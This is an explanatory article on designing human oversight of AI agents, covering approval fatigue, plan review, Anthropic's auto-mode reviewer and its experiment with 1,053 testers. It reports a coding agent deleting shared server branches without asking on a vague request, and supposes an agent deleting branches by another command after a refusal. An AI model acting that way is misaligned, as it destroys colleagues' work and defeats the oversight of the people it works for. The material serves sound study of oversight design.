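# Human-in-the-loop design: asking people for the decisions that need them without burying them in confirmations

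## What a human in the loop does, and four ways to design the role

A system has a "human in the loop" when a person decides, corrects or approves something before the system continues. The phrase is older than today's AI, and people have used it for aircraft, weapons and the labelling of training data. They now also use it for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. Because an agent can do things like delete a file or send a message, its designers have to decide which steps should wait for a person.

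Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a useful test case from the company's internal incident log. A user told its coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on shared code that lets a programmer try changes without disturbing everyone else and merge them back when they are ready. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, while others sit on a server that the whole team uses. Deleting a branch from the server can destroy a colleague's unfinished work if nobody kept another copy. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match some of them and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

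### The same request under four designs

In bypass mode, the agent acts without asking for approval. According to *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, this setting switches off permission prompts and safety checks, so nearly every command runs immediately. The person knows little beyond what they typed until a colleague complains. They have some control, but only before the run starts. Deny rules, which list things the agent may never do, still apply in bypass mode, so a user who had forbidden deletions on the server would have lost nothing. But to rely on such rules, the user has to foresee the mistake. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the authors' own company, Microsoft. One kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete, while another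 had barely looked at the settings.

Now suppose the agent asks permission for every command. Each request is an approval prompt, which asks for permission to take one specific action and is usually answered yes or no. (Claude Code's Manual mode is a milder version, since it lets read-only commands through.) The user approves commands to list the local branches, list the shared ones, and look up the last change on each before reaching the prompt that matters, a delete command with a pattern in it. The prompt shows exactly what the agent will run, but the user may still not know which branches the pattern will match or whose work is on them. They can refuse, but they can't use a yes or no to tell the agent to delete only the local branches.

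Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes may well be harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But it means a bad command tends to come after a run of good ones, when users may already have approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many similar prompts.

In another version, the agent works alone and shows the result at the end. The user may then know more than in any other version, because there is a complete list of what was deleted, but has the least ability to change the outcome. The value of this late review depends on reversibility, meaning how easily and completely a person can undo an action. Late review can be very useful for ordinary code edits, because the version-control system keeps the earlier text. For a deleted shared branch, its value depends on whether somebody still has a copy.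 An agent could make recovery more likely by saving each branch under another name before deleting it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar but more general recommendation to prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins over final actions.

The person also has to spot the mistake in the record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies of a computer-using agent and finds that participants missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps at length with summaries in between. An example of such an error is one branch belonging to someone else in a list of seventeen deleted branches.

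Finally, the agent can investigate first and then ask the one question that matters. Suppose it finds eleven local branches whose work is already in the main code, and six on the server, two of them with recent changes by other people. It can learn this without changing anything, but it can't tell whether the user meant to include the shared branches, so it asks. This is a clarifying question, a request for information or a preference that the agent lacks and cannot find out. The user now knows that there are two kinds of branch and that the answer decides what happens to the shared ones. Because the agent has deleted nothing, the user can still choose any scope.

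The single question only works if the agent recognises the ambiguity, and the agent in Anthropic's log went ahead without asking. Product defaults can also discourage questions. Claude Code's interactive sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and Anthropic notes that this mode nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. The second model is supposed to catch the branch deletion because the request was too vague to cover it. That may well save the branches, but it doesn't establish what the user wanted.

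Strictly speaking, only the agent that asks permission for each command and the agent that asks its one question have a human in the loop, because the others never wait for a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use "on the loop" for a person who oversees an automated process without taking part in each decision.

### Plans, checkpoints and escalation

Real products mix these designs and add other stopping points. In plan review, a person checks the agent's plan before the agent carries out any of it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and explores, writes a plan, and normally leaves the code alone until the user approves. The user can send the plan back with comments or open it in a text editor and rewrite it. A user who read a line such as "delete branches on the server with no changes for 90 days" would spot the misreading at once. Users can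 also approve more than they intend, because one of the options accepts the plan and puts the session into auto mode with the same keystroke. Nothing guarantees that the agent will follow its plan, but several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent later did.

A checkpoint is a point in a task where the agent stops so that a person can check the work so far. In the branch case, a natural checkpoint is between the local deletions and the server deletion. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* puts checkpoints where the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope, and the server deletion is arguably all three.

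Escalation means passing a decision from the automated system to a person. Claude Code's auto mode escalates when the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total. Auto mode then pauses and the user starts getting prompts again. Repeated blocks trigger the escalation, whatever the stakes of the particular action.

### What the person is there for

The phrase "human in the loop" covers so many arrangements partly because it has several histories. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes three. In aviation and the study of automation, which the paper traces to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", the human is an operator who watches a machine and steps in to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, including a 2012 Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots", the human must authorise a grave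 action before it happens. In machine learning, the human provides labels and corrections that help to train the model. Someone who clicks "yes" on a coding agent's prompt may be filling all three roles at once, probably without noticing.

Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, list nine roles that a human may fill, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and keeping somebody in a job. They argue that policymakers rarely state which role they want, so nobody can tell whether adding the person improved anything. For agents, five purposes matter most, and each requires something different from the user in the branch-cleaning example.

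**Preventing harm** requires someone who knows the facts, such as whose work is on the branches, and the user may not be the best person to ask. Human checks can prevent many errors and still miss many others. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit of Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which found that 93% of the fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The comparison wasn't controlled, and one group may have had easier cases, but the reviewers still let through many false accusations.

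When **supplying a preference**, the user decides something like whether "old" means three months or a year, so there is no error to catch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) follows one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent that treats the user as a consultant asks what they need from the report. An agent that treats the user as an approver picks a casual, bulleted format and asks them to confirm it. Both agents ask one question, but an approver who says yes may simply have no strong objection.

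**Authorising** an action depends on who has the right to permit it and exactly what they permitted. Anthropic's auto mode applies a strict version of this. To clear a blocked action, the user's message must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" (overwrite the history on the server) is not enough unless the message also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Users also can't authorise something they have no right to permit, such as deleting a colleague's work, however well informed they are.

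**Carrying responsibility** is the purpose that goes wrong most unpleasantly. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide but kept buying a modified version of the same system. The captain's place in the loop gave the Navy someone to blame. People seem to sense when they have responsibility without a real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and felt less of a causal link to its crash, than participants who had one.

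**Providing feedback for training** lets a developer train the model on a person's answers after the task is over. If the developer counts approvals as signs of success, a tired approval has the same effect on training as a careful one. Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less careful. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect.

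### When involvement is meaningful

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that oversight exists to reduce risk, and identifies four things a person needs in order to reduce it. They need causal power, meaning they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation and what they could do about it. They need self-control, the ability to choose an action and follow through. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they want to do the job.

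For the user of an agent, this means understanding the choice, having the time and competence to make it, being able to change the outcome, and being asked while the answer still matters. A user who is shown a list of branches the agent has already deleted may meet every condition except the last. A user asked to approve a delete command that contains a pattern can stop it but may well not understand it. Competence and time can also fail separately, since an expert with forty prompts to answer in a morning has the competence but not the time. Self-control can depend on the work as well as on the person's character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

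People can seem to have the power to change an outcome when they don't. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option", and one of their examples is a stop button that doesn't work. With an agent, this would happen if a person refused to let it delete some branches and it then deleted them with a different command.

Fitting intentions are the difficult condition to meet when overseeing agents, because the overseer is usually also the user. Someone who has delegated a chore wants it finished, and each prompt delays that.

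### Counting prompts measures something else

An agent that stops often can be less responsive to its user than one that stops once, so the number of stops is a poor measure of human involvement. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents a test from the philosophy of meaningful human control. Under this test, a system tracks a person's reasons if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. Two users might type the same request when one wants only the local branches gone and the other wants everything gone. If the agent asks the single question, they get different results. If it shows a dozen prompts that both users approve out of habit, they get the same result, and the first user's colleagues lose their work.

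Fewer prompts are not always better. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line the agent writes, because coworkers make decisions that rely on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. These approvals are frequent, but they are real review. Others in the same study let the agent run freely on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration, and neither approach is obviously wrong.

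A person can also be heavily involved without being prompted during routine work. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well not have delegated, but if she only reviews them at the end of the month, a confidential draft may already have gone out. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, inspect what happened afterwards, and revise the rules. She would exercise most of her judgment before the agent starts, so a count of prompts wouldn't measure it.

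The number of prompts and the quality of the answers are separate measures, but they affect each other. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure, so adding prompts for safety can leave reviewers with less attention for the one that needs it.

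## What repeated approval prompts do to the person answering

People respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Approval prompts can cause it quickly, partly because they reward people for saying yes.

### How approving becomes a habit

Suppose a developer's coding agent asks for approval before each command. It first asks to run the project's tests. She reads the command, sees nothing wrong and approves. It then asks to install a library that the project already uses, to run the tests again, and to tidy the layout of some files. All of these commands are harmless, so her careful reading never changes her answer.

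Approving also brings an immediate reward, because the agent continues and the task gets closer to done. Refusing stops the work, and the person has to explain what they wanted instead. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, they would have to read for nearly three hours, on average, to find one dangerous command. Someone who approved everything would be right 999 times out of a thousand and might not learn about the one mistake for weeks.

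The prompts look alike, with the same box and buttons and only a line or two of text that changes. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain that the brain forms a model of something when it first sees it, automatically compares later sights with that model, and pays less attention to whatever matches. The developer may therefore recognise the box before she has read the command inside it. When the agent asks to delete a shared branch in the same box, she may rubber-stamp the request, approving it without examining it.

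Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found that visual processing dropped dramatically after only the second exposure. Repetition also makes people respond faster, which is useful as long as the right answer never changes. In the experiments in *Making & Breaking Interface Habits*, people who kept choosing between the same options got faster over 80 trials in a laboratory and over 22 days of scattered everyday use, but they lost much of the gain when the experimenters disrupted the habit.

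A habit of dismissing one kind of notice can also carry over to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people online to sort pictures into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a small notice reporting their score. A security warning replaced the notice after the first picture for half of them, and after the fifteenth for the other half, who had by then dismissed 14 notices. One warning, a website's request for the user's location, looked much like the score notice, and the odds that people would click through it were 2.6 times as high after the 14 notices. The odds rose less, and on weaker evidence, for a similar-looking request to install a browser extension. They did not rise for two warnings that looked quite different.

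The participants in the late group had never seen the security warning before, but they had got used to boxes that looked like it. A developer who has seen years of cookie notices and "are you sure?" dialogs may therefore already be used to a coding agent's approval prompts on the first day.

The experiment also checked for tiredness by showing some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of the warning. Those who saw it late responded no faster than those who saw it early. If the task had simply worn people out, or taught them to dismiss anything on the screen, the late group should have responded faster. So "approval fatigue" is a slightly misleading name, at least for a five-minute task, because people can stop looking at warnings without being tired. Over a whole working day, ordinary tiredness may well add to the problem.

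### Warnings in operating systems and browsers

Microsoft ran into approval fatigue with Windows Vista, whose User Account Control feature asked for approval before any program changed the system. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008) called it Vista's most maligned feature. Fathi, who ran core operating-system development at Microsoft, published data on the prompts in *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post on the company's engineering blog. People with administrator accounts approved 89% of them. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one at all. Fathi wrote that the company was worried people were answering out of habit.

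After Vista's first major update, Service Pack 1, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from half to a third, and the approval rate rose slightly, to 91%. People evidently didn't start refusing when they saw fewer prompts, although the remaining prompts may also have been more legitimate. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes a new default in Windows 7 that stopped asking users about changes they made to Windows settings themselves but still asked about changes that programs tried to make.

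Approval rates don't show what people missed. To measure that, an experimenter has to change the prompt and see who notices. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid 872 people online to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first the box showed a running count of boxes answered, and "yes" was the only button that worked. Then, without notice, an instruction to press "no" and finish early replaced the count. Only 14% of people followed it the first time it appeared. People who had answered just 22 boxes did no better than those who had answered many more, so most of the loss of attention happened within the first couple of dozen. Vance and colleagues list a 2014 follow-up by some of the same researchers, in which showing the box more often cut the share who noticed a change to about a third.

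Some participants got a version of the box that made them deal with the changing line, for example by retyping it, before they could click "yes". Between 44% and 74% of them noticed the instruction at once. People could evidently read the text but had stopped looking at it. The line had never mattered to any decision until it changed, whereas the command in an approval prompt always matters, so habituation to real prompts could be weaker. The slower versions may also have annoyed people into trying "no" as soon as it became available, which would make those designs look more effective than they were.

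The app-store experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* is closer to real life. For three weeks, 102 students visited an app store that the researchers had secretly built, and installed three apps each weekday on their own phones. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had given the students a list of four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos, quizzed them on it, and warned that they could lose their course credit for recommending too many dangerous apps. At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%. The average student saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than most coding agents would produce in manual mode.

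Refusals recovered partly after a day or more without warnings, as habituation theory predicts. Vance and colleagues also discuss another explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so they may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were empty, and changing the design can't fix that. The researchers point out that this can't explain the gap between 55% and 76%, because both groups had the same harmless experience. But it could explain why even the students with changing warnings slid from 87% to 76%. Probably the students both became habituated and learned that the warnings were empty, and both happen to someone approving an agent's commands.

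People don't ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million real security warnings over two months. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings that a site would install malicious software or was a fake built to steal passwords. Those warnings are almost always right. Warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity often result from a badly configured server. Firefox users clicked through 33% of these, and Chrome users 70%.

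Akhawe and Felt couldn't isolate the cause because the two browsers differed in several ways. Firefox remembered a site that the user had chosen to trust, while Chrome showed the same warning at every visit, so Chrome users saw more repeated warnings but could also be counted more often. Comparing error types within Chrome avoids the differences between browsers. The most common type of identity error, which made up 56% of the total, had a click-through rate of 82%, while expired certificates, at 18% of the total, had a rate of 57%. Users also clicked through the common error faster. About half did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. They also found hints that technically skilled users, such as people on Linux or on early test versions of the browsers, click through some warnings more often, which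 is a concern for coding agents because their users are mostly technical.

An interruption from an approval prompt is less informative than one from any of these warnings. A browser shows a malware warning because it has found a reason for suspicion, whereas most approval prompts appear because the agent is trying to take an action that isn't on a list of permitted ones. The prompt looks much the same whether that action is running a routine test or deleting a database.

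### Alerts in clinics

Doctors and nurses have long faced a similar problem. Software for prescriptions and patient records interrupts them with alerts about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and they dismiss most of these. Dismissing an alert, like approving an agent's action, is the habitual response that lets people get on with their work.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated why clinicians dismiss alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts repeated one the same clinician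 had already seen for the same patient in the same year.

With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. The likelihood fell by a further 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload, measured by the number of patients and visits, made no difference. If that result carries over to developers, a busy day does less harm than a day full of pointless questions. But patients per year is a crude measure of workload that leaves out time pressure and interruptions.

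Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to start high and decline as the novelty wore off, as it would under the simplest account of habituation. Only one reminder followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably declined because more patients had already had the jab elsewhere as the season went on. They concluded that clinicians respond to how much uninformative material they have to sort through, not to how long they have known a particular alert. However, they also cite an earlier trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

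Six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so their attention to alerts may already have been low. *The Fog of Warnings* suggests another way to reconcile the results. If people get used to similar alerts as a group, a new one may already seem familiar, and its acceptance rate would start low and stay low. As far as the published analysis shows, nobody has tested this explanation on these clinicians.

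The study was observational, and the researchers couldn't tell which dismissals were mistakes. Many were surely correct, since doctors often have information that the software lacks. Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. The difference could be habit, or the original reason for dismissing the reminder may still have applied.

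More recent reviews broadly agree that a high volume of alerts does harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, reports that 30 of 48 studies on alerts from wearable monitors in hospitals found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, also from 2026, cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported less vigilance than nurses who got fewer than 10. The vigilance finding relies on the nurses' own reports, and feelings are an unreliable guide here. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. Asking users whether prompts tire them would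 miss people who, like this clinician, don't rely on the prompts.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reported a controlled experiment on an agent's approval prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it could do no damage.

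Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate (the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops) of 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, so both stopped 137 and 110 got past both. In this experiment, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, and adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

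Testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The older research would predict that decline. More surprisingly, testers who had answered few prompts still approved the dangerous command about five times in six, so repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers probably brought the habit from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

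The decline also needs some caution because Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the early and late groups, or whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. If the fastest clickers were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group would have contained more careless testers from the start.

According to the same announcement, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in the spring, so the refusal rate has fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. This may mean that users have become less careful, or that newer models propose fewer bad commands. Neither rate shows on its own how carefully people review the prompts.

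Users behave very differently when the agent shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and contain choices that users are likely to have opinions about. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch something dangerous. But a rate that high suggests that users still read what the agent shows them, at least when there is something to decide.

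### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers, so it had good reason to hope that people would score low and its own check would score high. Microsoft's figures on Vista deserve a little more trust in this respect, because Microsoft released them even though they made it look bad. Outside reaction to Anthropic's announcement was mixed. In a blog post titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the safety claims, especially the claim that auto mode resists instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

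The testers may not have behaved as they would have on their own projects, because they had nothing of their own to lose and were being paid to finish a task. This is a bigger doubt about the 13.6% than chance, since with 1,053 testers the margin of error is only about two percentage points. According to *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), a doctoral thesis, one of the basic obstacles in research on warnings is that people take more risks in a laboratory than in daily life. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to complete the task.

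A 2007 experiment, which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues summarise, gives a rough idea of how much real stakes matter. Participants did online banking while the experimenters showed them increasingly alarming signs that it was unsafe. Two thirds of those playing a role with made-up details ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. If real stakes also halved the misses of Anthropic's testers, the testers would have caught about 57% of the dangerous commands, four times the published figure but still well short of auto mode's 89%. That estimate is only a guess from a different task.

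Anthropic doesn't report asking the testers afterwards whether they had noticed the command, so the results don't distinguish testers who never looked at it from those who read it and didn't care because it was only a test machine. The testers' skills are also a little unclear. The announcement's text calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption, which Willison quotes, calls them "paid developers". A person who can't read shell commands would fail this test however few prompts they had seen.

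A reviewer's false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, also matters, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate. Anthropic doesn't give this figure for either side of the experiment. In its earlier tests, the automated check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's employees, so it probably didn't do better by blocking everything.

The experiment may have been too easy because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible problem-solving taken one step too far. When Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions of that sort, it missed 17%, compared with 11% in the experiment. People would presumably find the real ones harder too. However, some of those 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects do sometimes catch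 such mistakes.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, about as grave as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. The users who approved actions manually let harmful ones through even though their own projects were at stake. The comparison between the modes is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used different ones for different kinds of work, and because it excludes unflagged sessions.

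The exact 13.6% shouldn't be applied to other settings, but the general finding holds up well that people who answer a long series of similar and mostly harmless prompts will miss many of the rare dangerous ones. Researchers with no stake in coding agents had found this years earlier in students, online workers and browser users. Anthropic's claim that an automated check is better than a typical user at spotting clearly dangerous commands also looks right, given the size of the gap. It is much less certain how much of the failure comes from repetition, because the testers did so badly at the start.

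None of this evidence covers someone who owns a critical system and gets one unusual request about it in a week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. When it first described auto mode, it also conceded that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, though nobody has measured how many such people there are.

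## Working without prior approval

Some developers avoid approval prompts. Claude Code offers several ways to do this, and Anthropic has published figures on how common each had become by June 2026. At that time, Claude Code still asked before each action by default.

### How people leave the loop

The most drastic way to work without prior approval is bypass mode, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in it. A smaller step is to click "don't ask again" when a prompt appears. About 62% of users had either done that for a shell command (a command-line instruction) or used bypass mode. That figure counts anyone who did either even once, so it includes people who silenced the prompts for a single harmless test as well as people who always work this way.

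Users can also write allow-rules, which are lines in a settings file that name commands the agent may run without asking. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands by hand. A rule can be as narrow as the project's own test command, but 5% had rules that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed any command starting with the name of an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives. With a rule that allows Python, the user still gets a prompt if the agent tries to delete a folder with the ordinary delete command, but not if it does so with a line of Python. Anthropic describes such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

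The announcement doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that covers almost anything. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of active users wrote such a rule.

Many of these people probably didn't realise how much they had allowed, whereas someone who turns on bypass mode at least knows they have done it. A developer tired of approving Python scripts may think she has allowed only the scripts she has in mind, and the rule doesn't mention that scripts can delete files.

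Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so the commands they cover go to the reviewing model. The rules apply again when the user switches modes. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Auto mode became the default in August, so new subscribers no longer have to turn it on to work without prior approval.

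How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the person than on the job. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes individual habits, such as one developer trusting an agent with tests but not with planning. Still, if people mainly set an agent's freedom by what could go wrong, the activity should matter more than this. About 39% of developers gave agents a lot of independence on security and compliance work, compared with 53% on testing.

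### Supervising by interruption

Developers who stop approving individual actions may still monitor the agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, argues for this approach.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent runs without any manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had simply stopped paying attention. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user.) Anthropic's explanation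 is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Letting agents work without prior approval is reasonable partly because people can usually correct mistakes later. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public programming interface as irreversible. Software also suits this approach because people can run and compare code before they release it. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, and argues that what matters is whether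 they can monitor the agent and intervene.

However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Users who approve each action can object by refusing at the prompt, but without prompts they have to interrupt. A turn without prompts can also contain many more actions, so people could interrupt a larger share of turns while stepping in less often per action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

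The study's most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

People mostly interrupted agents for reasons other than danger. Anthropic's model sorted half a million interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to use interruption mostly to steer the agent, and it may work well for that but offer little protection against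 a sudden harmful act.

Agents also stop themselves. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, on the most complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The lack of close supervision would matter less if agents reliably stopped at the right moments, but Anthropic concedes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong times.

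Independent data is less reassuring. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The agent stopped much less often than Anthropic had reported. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, since Anthropic's ratio is for the hardest ones and the 3% is an average over all of them. The developers who shared their logs were also early adopters, and the two teams may have counted stops differently. Nobody has yet applied one definition to both sets of data, so it would be unwise to count on the agent's own pauses to make up for a person's inattention.

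Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent far more often after it had finished a turn than while it was working. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in what developers saved to their projects. Correcting the agent afterwards works for code, which a user can rewrite or discard, but it doesn't help with a message the agent has already sent.

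Frequent corrections don't guarantee that people catch the important problems. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or none of it. Yet work written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for work written entirely by humans. The kinds of project involved may explain some of the difference.

### Why it is hard to take over after watching

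People need skill as well as a stop button to be able to intervene. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants where machines handled normal running and a human operator had to take over when something went wrong. She mainly argues that the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment, but automation has taken away the practice that would have maintained it, so even an expert may be a beginner again after months of monitoring.

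The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge describes operators of manually run plants arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used the time to build up predictions and decisions for later, which takes longer than reading the dials. A person who has only been watching has few of these ready and, if they have to act fast, does so on very little information.

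Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A developer who leaves an agent alone for that long returns to files she didn't write or plan. If something is broken, she has to work out which of the agent's choices caused the problem before she can tell the agent what to do instead.

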